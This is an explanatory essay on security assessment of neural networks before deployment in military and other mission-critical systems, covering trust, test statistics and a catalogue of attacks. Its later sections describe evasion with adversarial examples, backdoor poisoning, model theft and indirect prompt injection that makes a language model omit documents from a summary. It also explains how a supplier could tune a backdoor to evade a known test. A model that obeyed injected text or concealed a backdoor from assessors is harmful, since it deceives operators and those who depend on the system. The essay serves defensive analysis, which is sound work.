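# Security assessment of deep learning before deployment in mission-critical systems, and its role in building trust

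## The claim and the terms it uses

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds software from neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Armed forces, intelligence services and companies are putting these networks into mission-critical systems, the ones they cannot do without. Many of the people responsible argue for a security assessment before deployment, in which specialists examine a model (a trained network) and the system around it for ways an adversary could deliberately make them fail, leak information or misbehave. Advocates expect these assessments to catch dangerous weaknesses in time and to give people good reason to trust and adopt the systems that pass.

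One prominent statement of the claim comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. TrojAI dealt with backdoors, also called trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) advise organisations to set up a dedicated "AI Red Team" or a certification body to test models rigorously before deployment in critical systems. A red team is a group with permission to play the attacker. They also write that standardised testing can help ensure trust in the systems that companies and government agencies will use.

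DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, makes a stronger claim in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), which announces a red-teaming programme called SABER. If successful, the programme "would ultimately ensure that warfighters can trust the AI" to complete their mission. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, was more careful in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. He said that the army has to know it can trust its unmanned vehicles before it fields them, and that thorough red-teaming is part of that.

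Companies use the same idea in advertising. On its product page for *FortiLayer*, a testing tool, ObjectSecurity invites buyers to "gain assurance that your model is secure and compliant", which is evidence only of what vendors promise. Concurrent Technologies and the US Military Academy are building a tool with a narrower aim, according to ExecutiveBiz's *CTC, West Point's RRC Partner on AI Security Assessment Tool*. It tries to steal models to find out which designs and training methods are most vulnerable to privacy leaks. Its results would cover only one family of attacks, far too little to show that a model is secure.

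### What a neural network is

The European Defence Agency, in *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), defines a neural network as two or more layers of neurons, connected by links with adjustable weights, that take in data and produce an output. A neuron here is a small calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

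The $x$ values are the inputs, the $w$ values are the weights, $b$ is an adjustable offset, and $f$ might be as simple as "replace any negative number with zero". The output $y$ becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. A network with many layers between input and output is called deep.

A drone's camera might feed such a network. The input is the brightness of every pixel, and the output is a score for each of a few labels, such as "truck", "person" and "empty ground". Before training, the weights are random, so the scores are useless. Developers then run thousands of labelled pictures through the network. After each batch, an algorithm measures how far the scores were from the right answers and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. When the error stops falling, the developers freeze the weights, and the drone runs the same calculation on pictures nobody has labelled.

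The finished network contains no definition of a truck. In conventional software, an engineer can usually trace a wrong answer to the lines of code that produced it. A single weight of 0.37 in a network has no meaning on its own, because its effect depends on the other weights and on the picture. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights. The European Defence Agency's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025) lists "incomprehensible behaviour" as a separate risk category, in which the algorithm is so complex that developers cannot tell what causes its wrong predictions.

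Researchers can extract some information from a network's weights, so the claim that nobody can read them needs qualifying. Reese and colleagues report that statistical oddities in the weights can reveal a backdoor, mainly in smaller models and when analysts have reference models for comparison. In large, complex models, these oddities become too faint to stand out. Finding a backdoor this way still doesn't let analysts predict from the weights what a network will do with a given picture.

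Testers also cannot try every input. There are $256^{10{,}000}$ possible greyscale images of just 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Any test covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so assessors have to choose that fraction well or prove something about the rest.

### Mission-critical and safety-critical

The European Defence Agency takes its definitions of "mission-critical" and "safety-critical" from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety. An item is mission-critical if its failure could prevent a force from accomplishing its mission or deprive it of a critical capability. It is safety-critical if the consequences of a mishap involving it would fall into either of the standard's two most severe classes, "catastrophic" and "critical".

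The agency illustrates the difference with a military aircraft. It counts stealth shaping, flares that draw off heat-seeking missiles and a backup for jammed satellite navigation as mission-critical, since they help the aircraft survive against an enemy. A switch that prevents accidental missile launches on the ground is a safety measure. The agency concludes that mission-critical features address intentional hazards, while safety measures address accidental ones.

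The example is helpful, but it mixes the consequences of a failure with its cause. Both definitions classify items by the consequences, and neither mentions the cause. A flat battery can end a mission without any enemy action. It is cleaner to call a system mission-critical if its failure or corruption would stop an organisation from carrying out an essential task, whether or not lives are at stake, and to treat the cause separately. A bank's fraud filter can then be mission-critical without endangering anyone, and a targeting aid can be both mission-critical and safety-critical.

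Deep learning is already used in mission-critical systems. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, a language model (a large neural network that produces text), through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that the Pentagon is also adopting commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform. Whether any given use of that platform is mission-critical depends on the task. Bastian described to SIGNAL Media rugged driverless vehicles that use sensors and machine learning to cross military terrain. Their intended jobs include resupply and evacuating casualties.

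### Security, safety and reliability

The drone's camera can fail its users in ways that call for different kinds of test.

The European Defence Agency defines reliability as a model's capacity to perform specific tasks accurately and predictably under given conditions. Suppose the developers trained the drone's network on summer pictures and it misses half the trucks after the first snowfall. The model is unreliable in snow, though nobody intended it to be. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study for the US Air Force, describes almost the same case, a model with no training data from freezing weather. It also includes slower causes, such as dirt building up on a sensor.

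Security concerns a deliberate adversary. An opponent might cover the trucks with a printed pattern designed in advance to push the network's score towards "empty ground". Or the opponent might have slipped doctored pictures into the training data a year earlier, so that the drone's reports omit any truck with a certain mark on its roof. In both cases the weather is fine, the camera is clean, and the network works as well as before on every other truck.

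Safety concerns harm. Suppose the drone uses the same network to choose a landing spot, and the network labels a yard with people in it as empty. Someone gets hurt. The injury is the same whether snow or a printed pattern produced the wrong label, and the definition of safety in MIL-STD-882E, freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, covers both. (The European Defence Agency's annex uses a narrower sense and traces safety risks to malfunction, human error and bad design.)

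Security needs its own kind of test because reliability measures average performance, and an adversary does not pick cases at random. If the network misses one truck in a thousand on a fair sample of test pictures, its reliability may be excellent. But an opponent who works out what the missed trucks have in common can put that feature on every truck, and the commander then faces a failure rate close to 100%.

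In the field it is often hard to tell an ordinary malfunction from an attack. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British Foreign Office, finds that this difficulty creates room for miscalculation and mistrust between states. The two problems also overlap technically. Reese and colleagues found that clean models pick up false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can potentially exploit these much like a planted trigger. A security assessment may therefore also find defects that no attacker planted, which is a point in its favour.

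### The argument in five premises

The advocates rarely set out their reasoning in full. Written as an argument, it needs five premises:

1. Neural networks have security weaknesses that ordinary testing does not show.
2. Assessment can find these weaknesses, or put a limit on them, before deployment.
3. The findings can support a sound decision to approve or refuse the system.
4. The findings still hold when the system is in use.
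5. People respond to the findings with justified trust, and adoption follows.

The first four premises would be enough to justify assessment as a precaution, even if it changed no soldier's or manager's mind. Premise 5 is needed only for the further claim about trust and adoption. That full claim is harder to establish because all five premises must be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

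Few specialists doubt that the weaknesses in premise 1 exist. The objection is that they may not matter much outside the laboratory. DARPA concedes on its *SABER* programme page that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems remain "largely unknown". Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild, and that researchers who ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories identified no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. The National Academies argued in 2023 that ordinary cyber threats, such as software flaws and insiders, frequently outweigh the new ones. These points don't refute the premise, because an unknown risk could be large, and detectors that work less well on big models provide poor evidence that those models are free of hidden triggers. But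 an organisation with a fixed security budget might do better to spend it on its networks and passwords first.

The size of the search is a problem for Premise 2. The National Academies call testing against all possible triggers intractable. Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfit, meaning that they perform well on models like those used to build them and worse on others. Bastian complained in the SIGNAL Media interview that assessors have been "overly focused on the model". An enemy can also attack the sensors, the data pipeline, the communication links or the surroundings the sensors observe, and a test of the model alone covers none of these.

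The trouble with premise 3 is that even thorough findings don't settle whether to approve a system. The usual way to judge a risk, as the European Defence Agency describes it, is to weigh the probability of a feared event against the severity of its impact. A red team can show that an attack works and how much damage it does, but not how likely anyone is to try it, so the official who signs the approval has a measurement of severity and something closer to a guess about probability. False alarms add to the difficulty, because natural shortcuts in clean models often set off TrojAI's detectors, and an official who took every alarm at face value would refuse sound systems.

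The objection to premise 4 is that an assessment can go out of date. The National Academies point out that even an update to a sensor's software can shift the data a model receives, and that retraining after deployment gives an adversary a new chance to feed in manipulated examples. Attack methods also change quickly. DARPA seems to accept the objection, since it describes SABER's exercises as "more than just one-off verifications", with continuous evaluation built in. If the objection is right, an assessment before deployment is at best the first of a series.

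As for premise 5, people may trust or distrust a machine for reasons that have little to do with its test results. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that US Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. In *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026), Michael Hiatt, an executive at the defence firm Epirus, discusses defence against drones and stresses that an operator's trust is crucial when there are only seconds to react. That leaves no time to read an assessment report, so the operator must already trust the system. The European Defence Agency adds an organisational condition, which is that operators are far less likely to make good and timely decisions if they expect to be treated unjustly for them afterwards.

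The word "justified" in premise 5 also means that assessment will not always lead to adoption. An honest assessment will sometimes find serious vulnerabilities, and the right response is then to trust the system less and delay its deployment. An agency that commissioned the assessment mainly to get the system into service would have reason to be disappointed, even though the assessment was done well.

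## What it means to trust a system

The fifth premise is that people respond to an assessment's findings with justified trust, and that adoption follows. Nobody can check this without knowing what counts as trust and how it differs from merely using a system or never having thought about its risks.

### Trust, reliance and confidence

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management research paper, gives an influential definition of trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to the trusting party, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. A convoy commander who sends trucks down a road because a drone's network labelled it empty is vulnerable in this way. If she sends a scout car ahead whatever the network reports, she risks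 little by using the drone and hardly needs to trust it.

Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody wants to bring him any. They also use the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. People are confident when they haven't considered the alternatives, like someone who leaves the house every morning without a weapon. Trust requires recognizing that things could go wrong and going ahead anyway. By this distinction, an operator who has never heard of backdoors may be confident in the drone without trusting it. He could first hear of them in a briefing on its security assessment, and would then lose his confidence before he had gained any trust in the drone.

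The 1995 definition applies only to a party that seems to act with a will of its own. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust more broadly, as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or an automated system, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

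Attitude and behaviour can therefore come apart. An operator may trust an automatic system and have no time to switch it on. Another may distrust a system and use it because of an order, a combination that *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses as "reliance without trust". This makes adoption poor evidence of trust. A ministry can buy a thousand assessed drones and order soldiers to fly them without changing anyone's attitude. (Engineers sometimes use the word for a computed quantity. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, attach a "trust opinion" to each of a network's predictions, which records how far reliable evidence supports it and is not a probability that the prediction is right.)

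### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers think that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Annette Baier, whom *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes, held that trust is reliance on someone's good will, as distinct from their "dependable habits". Russell Hardin thought that trusting someone requires believing that they have the right motives and count one's interests among their own. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) cites Nickel and Vaesen, who distinguish relying on someone, which means predicting what they will do, from trusting them, which means judging that they ought to do it.

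*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) retells an example from the philosopher Mark Ryan about a sexist boss who has done nothing inappropriate to his current female employees. They may consider him reliable because his record predicts decent behaviour, but his bad motives make him untrustworthy. A neural network has no motives. On Ryan's view, people can rely on it to do a job, but it lacks the qualities a moral agent needs to deserve trust.

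*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) keeps the word "trust" on the grounds that people treat AI as if it had intentions, so "reliance" doesn't describe what they feel. That is a good reason to study the feeling, but a soldier who believes that a drone wants to help him is mistaken, because the drone has no good will.

A better reply, at least for the assessment argument, is to drop the word "trust". The premise would then be that people rely on a system as far as the findings justify it, and that adoption follows. Justified reliance is enough for the army, which wants soldiers to use sound systems and avoid unsound ones.

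Baier's stronger notion of trust still applies to the people behind the machine, because anyone who buys a model depends on the good will of its developers, data suppliers and assessors. When a network relies on a cue such as snow, nobody intended the fault, so an engineer testing for reliability can consider only whether the network behaves dependably. But a backdoor is there because someone with access to the model bore ill will. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) answers the philosophical objection similarly, arguing that people rely on a technology and trust its supplier.

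Assessment reduces how much trust a user needs and, if done well, gives reasons for the rest. One worry is that it replaces trust instead of building it because, according to a University of Cambridge text on trust, "where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust". A complete proof that the drone would never mislabel a truck would indeed make trust unnecessary, but testers cannot try every input, so some uncertainty remains after any test.

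### Trustworthy to do what?

In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues for more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else, rather than more trust overall. She cites the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff as an example of misplaced trust. In her view, trustworthiness has to come first, and people have to judge it in particular respects. For example, she would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

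Jacovi and colleagues use a similar idea to define trust in AI. They call a behaviour that people expect of a model in a given context a "contract". To trust the model is to believe that it will meet the contract and to accept the risk that it won't. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can meet it. One contract for the drone might be to label 95% of trucks correctly in summer daylight. Another might be to label 80% correctly even when an opponent has stuck a printed pattern, up to half a metre across, on every truck. A model may meet the first contract but not the second. The word "secure" on a certificate doesn't specify a contract, so readers can't tell what behaviour to expect from the model.

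People can also trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They attribute several accidents to overtrust. Pilots of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control while the autopilot crashed the plane, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automatic controllers too little, and by rejecting them lost much of their benefit.

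Trust has good resolution when it closely follows differences in capability. Suppose one model labels 90% of attacked pictures correctly and another only 55%, but both receive the same approval stamp. Even sensible soldiers will trust the two models equally if they see only the stamp.

People can base their trust in a system on its performance, its inner workings or the purpose its designers intended. Little information is available about how a neural network works inside, so its users rely heavily on performance. Lee and See cite research which found that trust can be volatile when it has a single basis and quite stable when it has several. Soldiers who know only that a model passed its tests might abandon it after one bad failure, even one the assessors had warned about.

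### When trust is warranted

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring how much people trust the model, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring their trust again. If trust does not change, something other than the model's trustworthiness was causing it.

Their main example of unwarranted trust is trust based on an attractive interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good models and good interfaces, but a user who trusts a model because of its interface would trust it just as much if the model got worse. They cite a study in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing the doctors' accuracy, and another in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust. They concede that methods for telling warranted from unwarranted trust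 are underdeveloped.

Philosophers ordinarily use "warranted" more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it can mean justified, for instance by good evidence, or well-grounded, meaning that the trusted person is in fact trustworthy. Separate words are clearer. Trust is justified if the evidence for it is good, correct if the system deserves it, and warranted if the system's trustworthiness produces it.

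### Who has to trust, and what they can know

The official who approves a system can demand the full report, including its methods and failures, but may still be unable to tell whether the attacks in it were strong. Jacovi and colleagues describe how non-experts can gain trust "by proxy", through an expert's opinion, and add that choosing the expert is a matter of trust between people. The official must therefore consider whether the assessors were competent and whether they had any reason to please the supplier.

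A commander is more likely to receive a summary than the full assessment. She knows things the assessors did not, such as tomorrow's forecast and what the enemy tried last week. She most needs the summary to list the attacks and conditions that the tests covered, so that she can compare them with her mission.

An operator may know only that the system has been approved and what he has seen it do. His experience is evidence of ordinary reliability, but if no enemy has yet tried to fool the system, it is weak evidence of security. The approval can still give him a reason to trust the system. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, even when they know nothing about the individual. An approval can work the same way if the process behind it deserves respect.

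The public sees the least of a security assessment, because publishing a weapon's weaknesses would help an enemy. Outsiders may learn only that an assessment took place. People who live under the drone's flight path are also vulnerable to its errors, though they never agreed to be. They can't choose whether to rely on the drone and can only trust or distrust the institution that approved it.

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill (2009) warns that evidence which helps managers and boards hold an institution to account may not help the public decide whether to trust it. For example, patients sign consent forms they cannot understand, and school league tables are easy to read only because they assume exam marks in all subjects are equivalent. A single security grade for a neural network would have the same defect as league tables, because it would combine results from attacks that have little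 in common.

In her talk on rebuilding trust, O'Neill also gives an example of evidence that anyone can use. The shop where she buys her socks takes them back without asking questions. By making itself vulnerable to its customers, the shop shows that it believes its own claims. A supplier that accepted liability for hidden backdoors would send a similar signal, even to people who couldn't understand the test report.

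### Four test cases

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) sorts cases into warranted and unwarranted trust and distrust. A security assessment needs to record separately whether the trust or distrust is correct, because either can be unwarranted and still turn out to be right by luck.

| Case | Is trust present? | Is it warranted? | Is it correct? |
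|---|---|---|---|
| An approved model has an undiscovered backdoor | Yes | No, though it may be justified | No |
| Nobody has assessed a sound model, and a commander trusts it after a slick demonstration | Yes | No | Yes |
| An operator ignores good evidence that a model is sound | No, he distrusts it | No, the distrust is unwarranted | No |
| A faulty tool passes a model | Yes | No | Only if the model happens to be sound |

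Whether the official is right to trust the backdoored model depends largely on the contract. He may be right to trust it to label ordinary trucks, but he is wrong to trust it against an opponent who knows the trigger. His trust on that point cannot be warranted, because warranted trust is caused by trustworthiness, and the model is not trustworthy against such an opponent. His trust was still justified if competent assessors searched hard for backdoors and missed this one, but he had no good reason for it if they never looked.

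A commander who trusts an unassessed model because of a slick demonstration is lucky if the model turns out to be good. Her trust is then appropriate but not warranted, a combination that *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for. Her method is still bad, because an equally slick demonstration of a bad model would also have convinced her. A more cautious commander would withhold trust for lack of evidence. That isn't distrust, which Jacovi and colleagues define as including a belief that the system may let the user down. Her caution is reasonable, though it means she goes without a good tool.

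The operator who ignores the evidence resembles the paper-mill workers. A better assessment would not help him, because he isn't using the evidence that already exists. He may have watched the model fail in snow, which the assessors never tested, and so be weighing evidence they lacked. Or perhaps nobody gave him the findings in a form he could understand. If neither is true, his distrust is a mistake. A direct order might get him to use the system, but he would then rely on it while distrusting it as much as before.

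Suppose the faulty tool has a bug that makes it report "no weakness found" for every model. The official reads the report carefully and believes it. His trust comes from the bug, so he would trust the worst model just as readily. He may even be justified if he had no way of knowing about the bug.

### What a pass has to rule out

An assessment builds warranted trust only if a system that could not keep the contract under test would probably have failed the assessment.

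Jacovi and colleagues set a stricter condition by requiring a guarantee that only a model capable of keeping its contract can pass evaluation. Trust that comes from test results is, in their words, "trust in the evaluation scheme". It assumes that the test data represent the cases the model will meet, that those cases change little over time, and that the score measures what the contract promises. Tests on a sample of inputs cannot provide such a guarantee, so it is more realistic to require that a model that passes is probably capable of keeping its contract.

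How much a pass is worth follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})\,P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})\,P(\text{bad}) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})}$$

Suppose that suppliers submit 1,000 models, 100 of which are bad, and that an assessment tool passes 95% of the sound ones, or 855. If the tool also passes 95 of the bad models, 10% of the approved models are bad, the same share as before testing. If it rejects half of the bad models, that share falls to about 5.5%, and if it rejects 80 of them, the share falls to about 2.3%.

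Rejecting more models does not by itself make a pass more informative. A tool that rejects 95% of good and bad models alike would catch 95 of the 100 bad ones, but it would approve 5 bad models and 45 sound ones, so the share of bad models among those approved would again be 10%. A pass is evidence that a system is sound only if sound systems pass more often than bad ones.

The catch rate also depends on who made the bad models. O'Neill observed in her lecture on audit that the untrustworthy have to mask their untrustworthiness, and a supplier who plants a backdoor likewise has to hide it. A supplier who knows which test the buyer will run can try backdoors against it and submit one that it misses. A tool that catches 80% of backdoors in the laboratory may therefore catch almost none from that supplier. A catch rate is good evidence about hostile suppliers only if the people who built the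 test cases knew the test and were trying to beat it.

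## How neural networks can be attacked, and how likely attacks are

An assessor has to consider other attackers besides a supplier who hides a backdoor. An opponent who has never tampered with the drone's model might still fool it, copy it or learn what its developers trained it on. Premise 1 is that neural networks have security weaknesses like these and that ordinary testing does not reveal them. The evidence that the weaknesses exist is strong, but it is harder to judge how likely anyone is to exploit them. That likelihood affects how much of a security budget should go to protecting the model.

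### The main kinds of attack

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) catalogue the known attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, report AI 100-2 E2025 of NIST, the US standards institute. They classify attacks by what the attacker wants, can change and knows, which together make up a threat model. The attacker may want to make a system useless, make it wrong in chosen cases, or extract secrets from it. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send it inputs and see its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test how well a model would withstand the strongest possible attacker.

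Evasion attacks alter the input of a finished model so that it gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the printed pattern that hides trucks from the drone would be one. The attacker needs some control over what the sensor sees, which is easy to get if the trucks are the attacker's own. Designing the pattern is harder without the weights, but an attacker who can query the model can learn from its outputs, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who can't query it can train a substitute model, design the pattern against that, and hope that it also works on the real one. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed glasses frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. On a mission, evasion could hide real targets or make decoys look real. A related attack uses inputs that make a model consume far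 more time and energy than usual, which could matter on a drone with a small battery.

Poisoning happens during training and requires the attacker to change some of the training data or the training process itself. Crude poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, so developers usually notice it. Targeted poisoning changes the answers on only a few chosen inputs. A backdoor makes the model give wrong answers when an input contains a trigger. To use a backdoor planted through the data, the attacker needs access twice, first to add doctored examples and later to show the trigger to the deployed model. In a 2017 demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels, and the model misclassified pictures with the patch. Ordinary test pictures don't contain the trigger, so accuracy tests miss the backdoor.

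Privacy attacks and model theft usually require only the ability to query the model. An attacker may be able to use its answers to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, reconstruct some of the data, or infer general facts about it. If the drone's developers trained its network on secret reconnaissance pictures, a privacy attack could reveal which sites their side had been watching. In model theft, the attacker uses the answers to build a copy that performs about as well on the task. Vassilev and colleagues point out that theft is often a step towards another attack. An opponent with a good copy of the drone's network can test printed patterns on it in private, as many times as needed.

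Supply-chain attacks come through the companies and volunteers who provide models, data or code. The attacker must be one of these suppliers or corrupt one. Such an attack may work even when the training data is clean. In one published attack, the attacker manipulates the random numbers used in training to make the model worse at recognising chosen classes. One poisoned component can end up in every system whose developers build on it, so a single attack could affect many missions. Vassilev and colleagues call the design of models that withstand this kind of poisoning a critical open problem.

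Language models have a further weakness because they take in both instructions and information as text. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that makes the model depart from what its operators want. Direct injection comes from the person using the model. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in a web page or document that the model will read for someone else, and doesn't need the model's weights or a way into the network. An analyst who asks a model to summarise 200 captured documents might get a summary that omits the most important one because another contains a hidden instruction. If the model can also run commands or search databases, the attacker may be able to do so through it.

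### Why ordinary tests miss evasion

The arithmetic behind evasion is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which computes only a single neuron's weighted sum. Researchers had found adversarial examples for linear spam filters by 2004, about a decade before finding them for deep networks.

Suppose that a linear truck detector takes a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which gives it 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a score above zero means "truck". Someone now changes every pixel by 0.01, about two and a half of the 256 possible shades. The score changes by

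$$\Delta s = \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i\,\delta_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of a pixel and $\delta_i$ is the change in its brightness. Each term in the sum is either 0.0001 or −0.0001. An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one. All 10,000 terms are then negative, and the score falls by $10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1.0$.

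If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel out. The typical shift is $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0001 = 0.01$, so the worst case is a hundred times the typical one. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the picture and would be a thousand for a million pixels.

Suppose a truck scores 0.4. Random noise of this size could hide it only by shifting the score 40 times as much as it typically does, which would not happen in any feasible number of noisy test pictures. But an attacker who knows the weights could hide the truck by changing each pixel by 0.004, about one shade.

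Real test pictures differ by more than random noise. They include dusk, rain and dirty lenses, and some of these may change the score a lot. But a large change to the picture does not always have a large effect on the score. For example, if half of the weights are positive and half are negative, darkening the whole picture by 0.01 does not change the score. Testing on more ordinary pictures gives a better estimate of how the model does on such pictures, but very little information about the worst case.

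A deep network is not linear, so nobody can find its worst case by adding up weights, but it behaves almost like a linear model for very small changes to a given picture. The gradient, which lists how strongly the score responds to a slight change in each pixel, takes the place of the weights, and anyone who has the network can calculate it. One early attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel slightly in whichever direction worsens the score, as the attacker does in the example.

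The comparison becomes less accurate as the changes get bigger, because the gradient changes along the way. Stronger attacks, which testers also use, take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. The factor of 100 doesn't apply to deep networks in general, because some pixels matter much more than others and the gap between typical and worst cases depends on the network and the picture. Developers can narrow the gap by training on adversarial examples with the correct labels, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures. Near-linearity may be only part of the explanation. Vassilev and colleagues mention another explanation, that networks rely on features that don't match anything people perceive.

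Attackers outside the laboratory have less freedom than the attacker in the example. A pattern on a truck covers only some of the pixels and has to work at different distances and angles and in changing light. Attacks on programs or network traffic face a different limit, since a careless change may produce a program that won't run. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods designed for images often produce impossible inputs in these fields.

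### What real attackers do

Risk combines likelihood with consequence, and for a deliberate attack it helps to split the likelihood into the chance that someone tries and the chance that the attempt works:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}) \times \text{consequence}$$

The field has produced more than 11,000 papers since 2021, and they mostly help assessors estimate how likely an attack is to succeed if someone attempts it. They help less with estimating how likely an attempt is, which is the subject of the strongest objection to premise 1, at least when that premise is used as a reason for spending money.

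In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simple tactics against systems that use machine learning, and that security staff have sensibly given low priority to defences against more elaborate attacks. Part of the evidence is in a 2023 conference talk by Apruzzese and colleagues, who searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

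They also got data from a security company that runs a phishing detector. Such detectors check whether a web page looks like a well-known brand's page (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023, *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*). In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,000 pages according to the talk, or 4,600 according to Vassilev and colleagues' account of the study. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers identified about 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which are decades-old tricks, and none of them seemed to have used optimisation.

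This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have excluded any page by a skilled attacker that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence. The speakers' last answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)."

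Their economic argument may be more persuasive. An attacker will choose the easiest method that works, and computing gradients is rarely the easiest. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams that finished first and third used 320 and 608 queries and relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Real systems also have several layers. Facebook's spam detection, for example, mixes machine learning with other techniques at every layer, and only a few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. An attacker has to get past every layer, so fooling one network may achieve nothing.

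*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this objection to systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Outsiders cannot see such a system's gradients and have no easy way to query it. The paper repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one, and predicts that attackers will instead make simple changes blindly.

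An attacker can search for weak inputs without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes, keep whichever one fools the model most, and repeat. Gradients make the search faster, but the weak inputs exist either way. The paper assumes that such an attacker would behave much like its own gradient-based attack, but it did not observe one, so it shows that this kind of attack is possible, not whether people carry it out.

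Surveys of practitioners also indicate how common attacks are. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for a paper also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* and found that most had no good means of protecting their models. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Of these, 24 said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, but only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Three of the five were cases of evasion, and in two of those, both involving autonomous vehicles, the respondents doubted that the evasion was deliberate. One of the two poisoning cases was more clearly deliberate, as workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Other respondents described botnets and intruders who used their computers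 to mine cryptocurrency. When asked about their most pressing security challenges, respondents named ordinary security problems more often than attacks on machine learning.

A few of these people may have been attacked without noticing, and the 139 volunteers are not a random sample. Still, five cases is a small number, which fits the view that ordinary intrusions are more common.

In a later survey, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in their systems.

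| Attack | Condition it depends on | Share of respondents reporting the condition |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | Outsiders can obtain the model and send it inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Outsiders can send inputs but cannot obtain the model | 34.6% |
| Model theft | Outsiders can send inputs and see the answers | 35.3% |
| Backdoor through training data | Outsiders can reach the training data and later send inputs | 4.7% |
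| Backdoor in a ready-made model | Developers take someone else's model and train it further | 48.1% |

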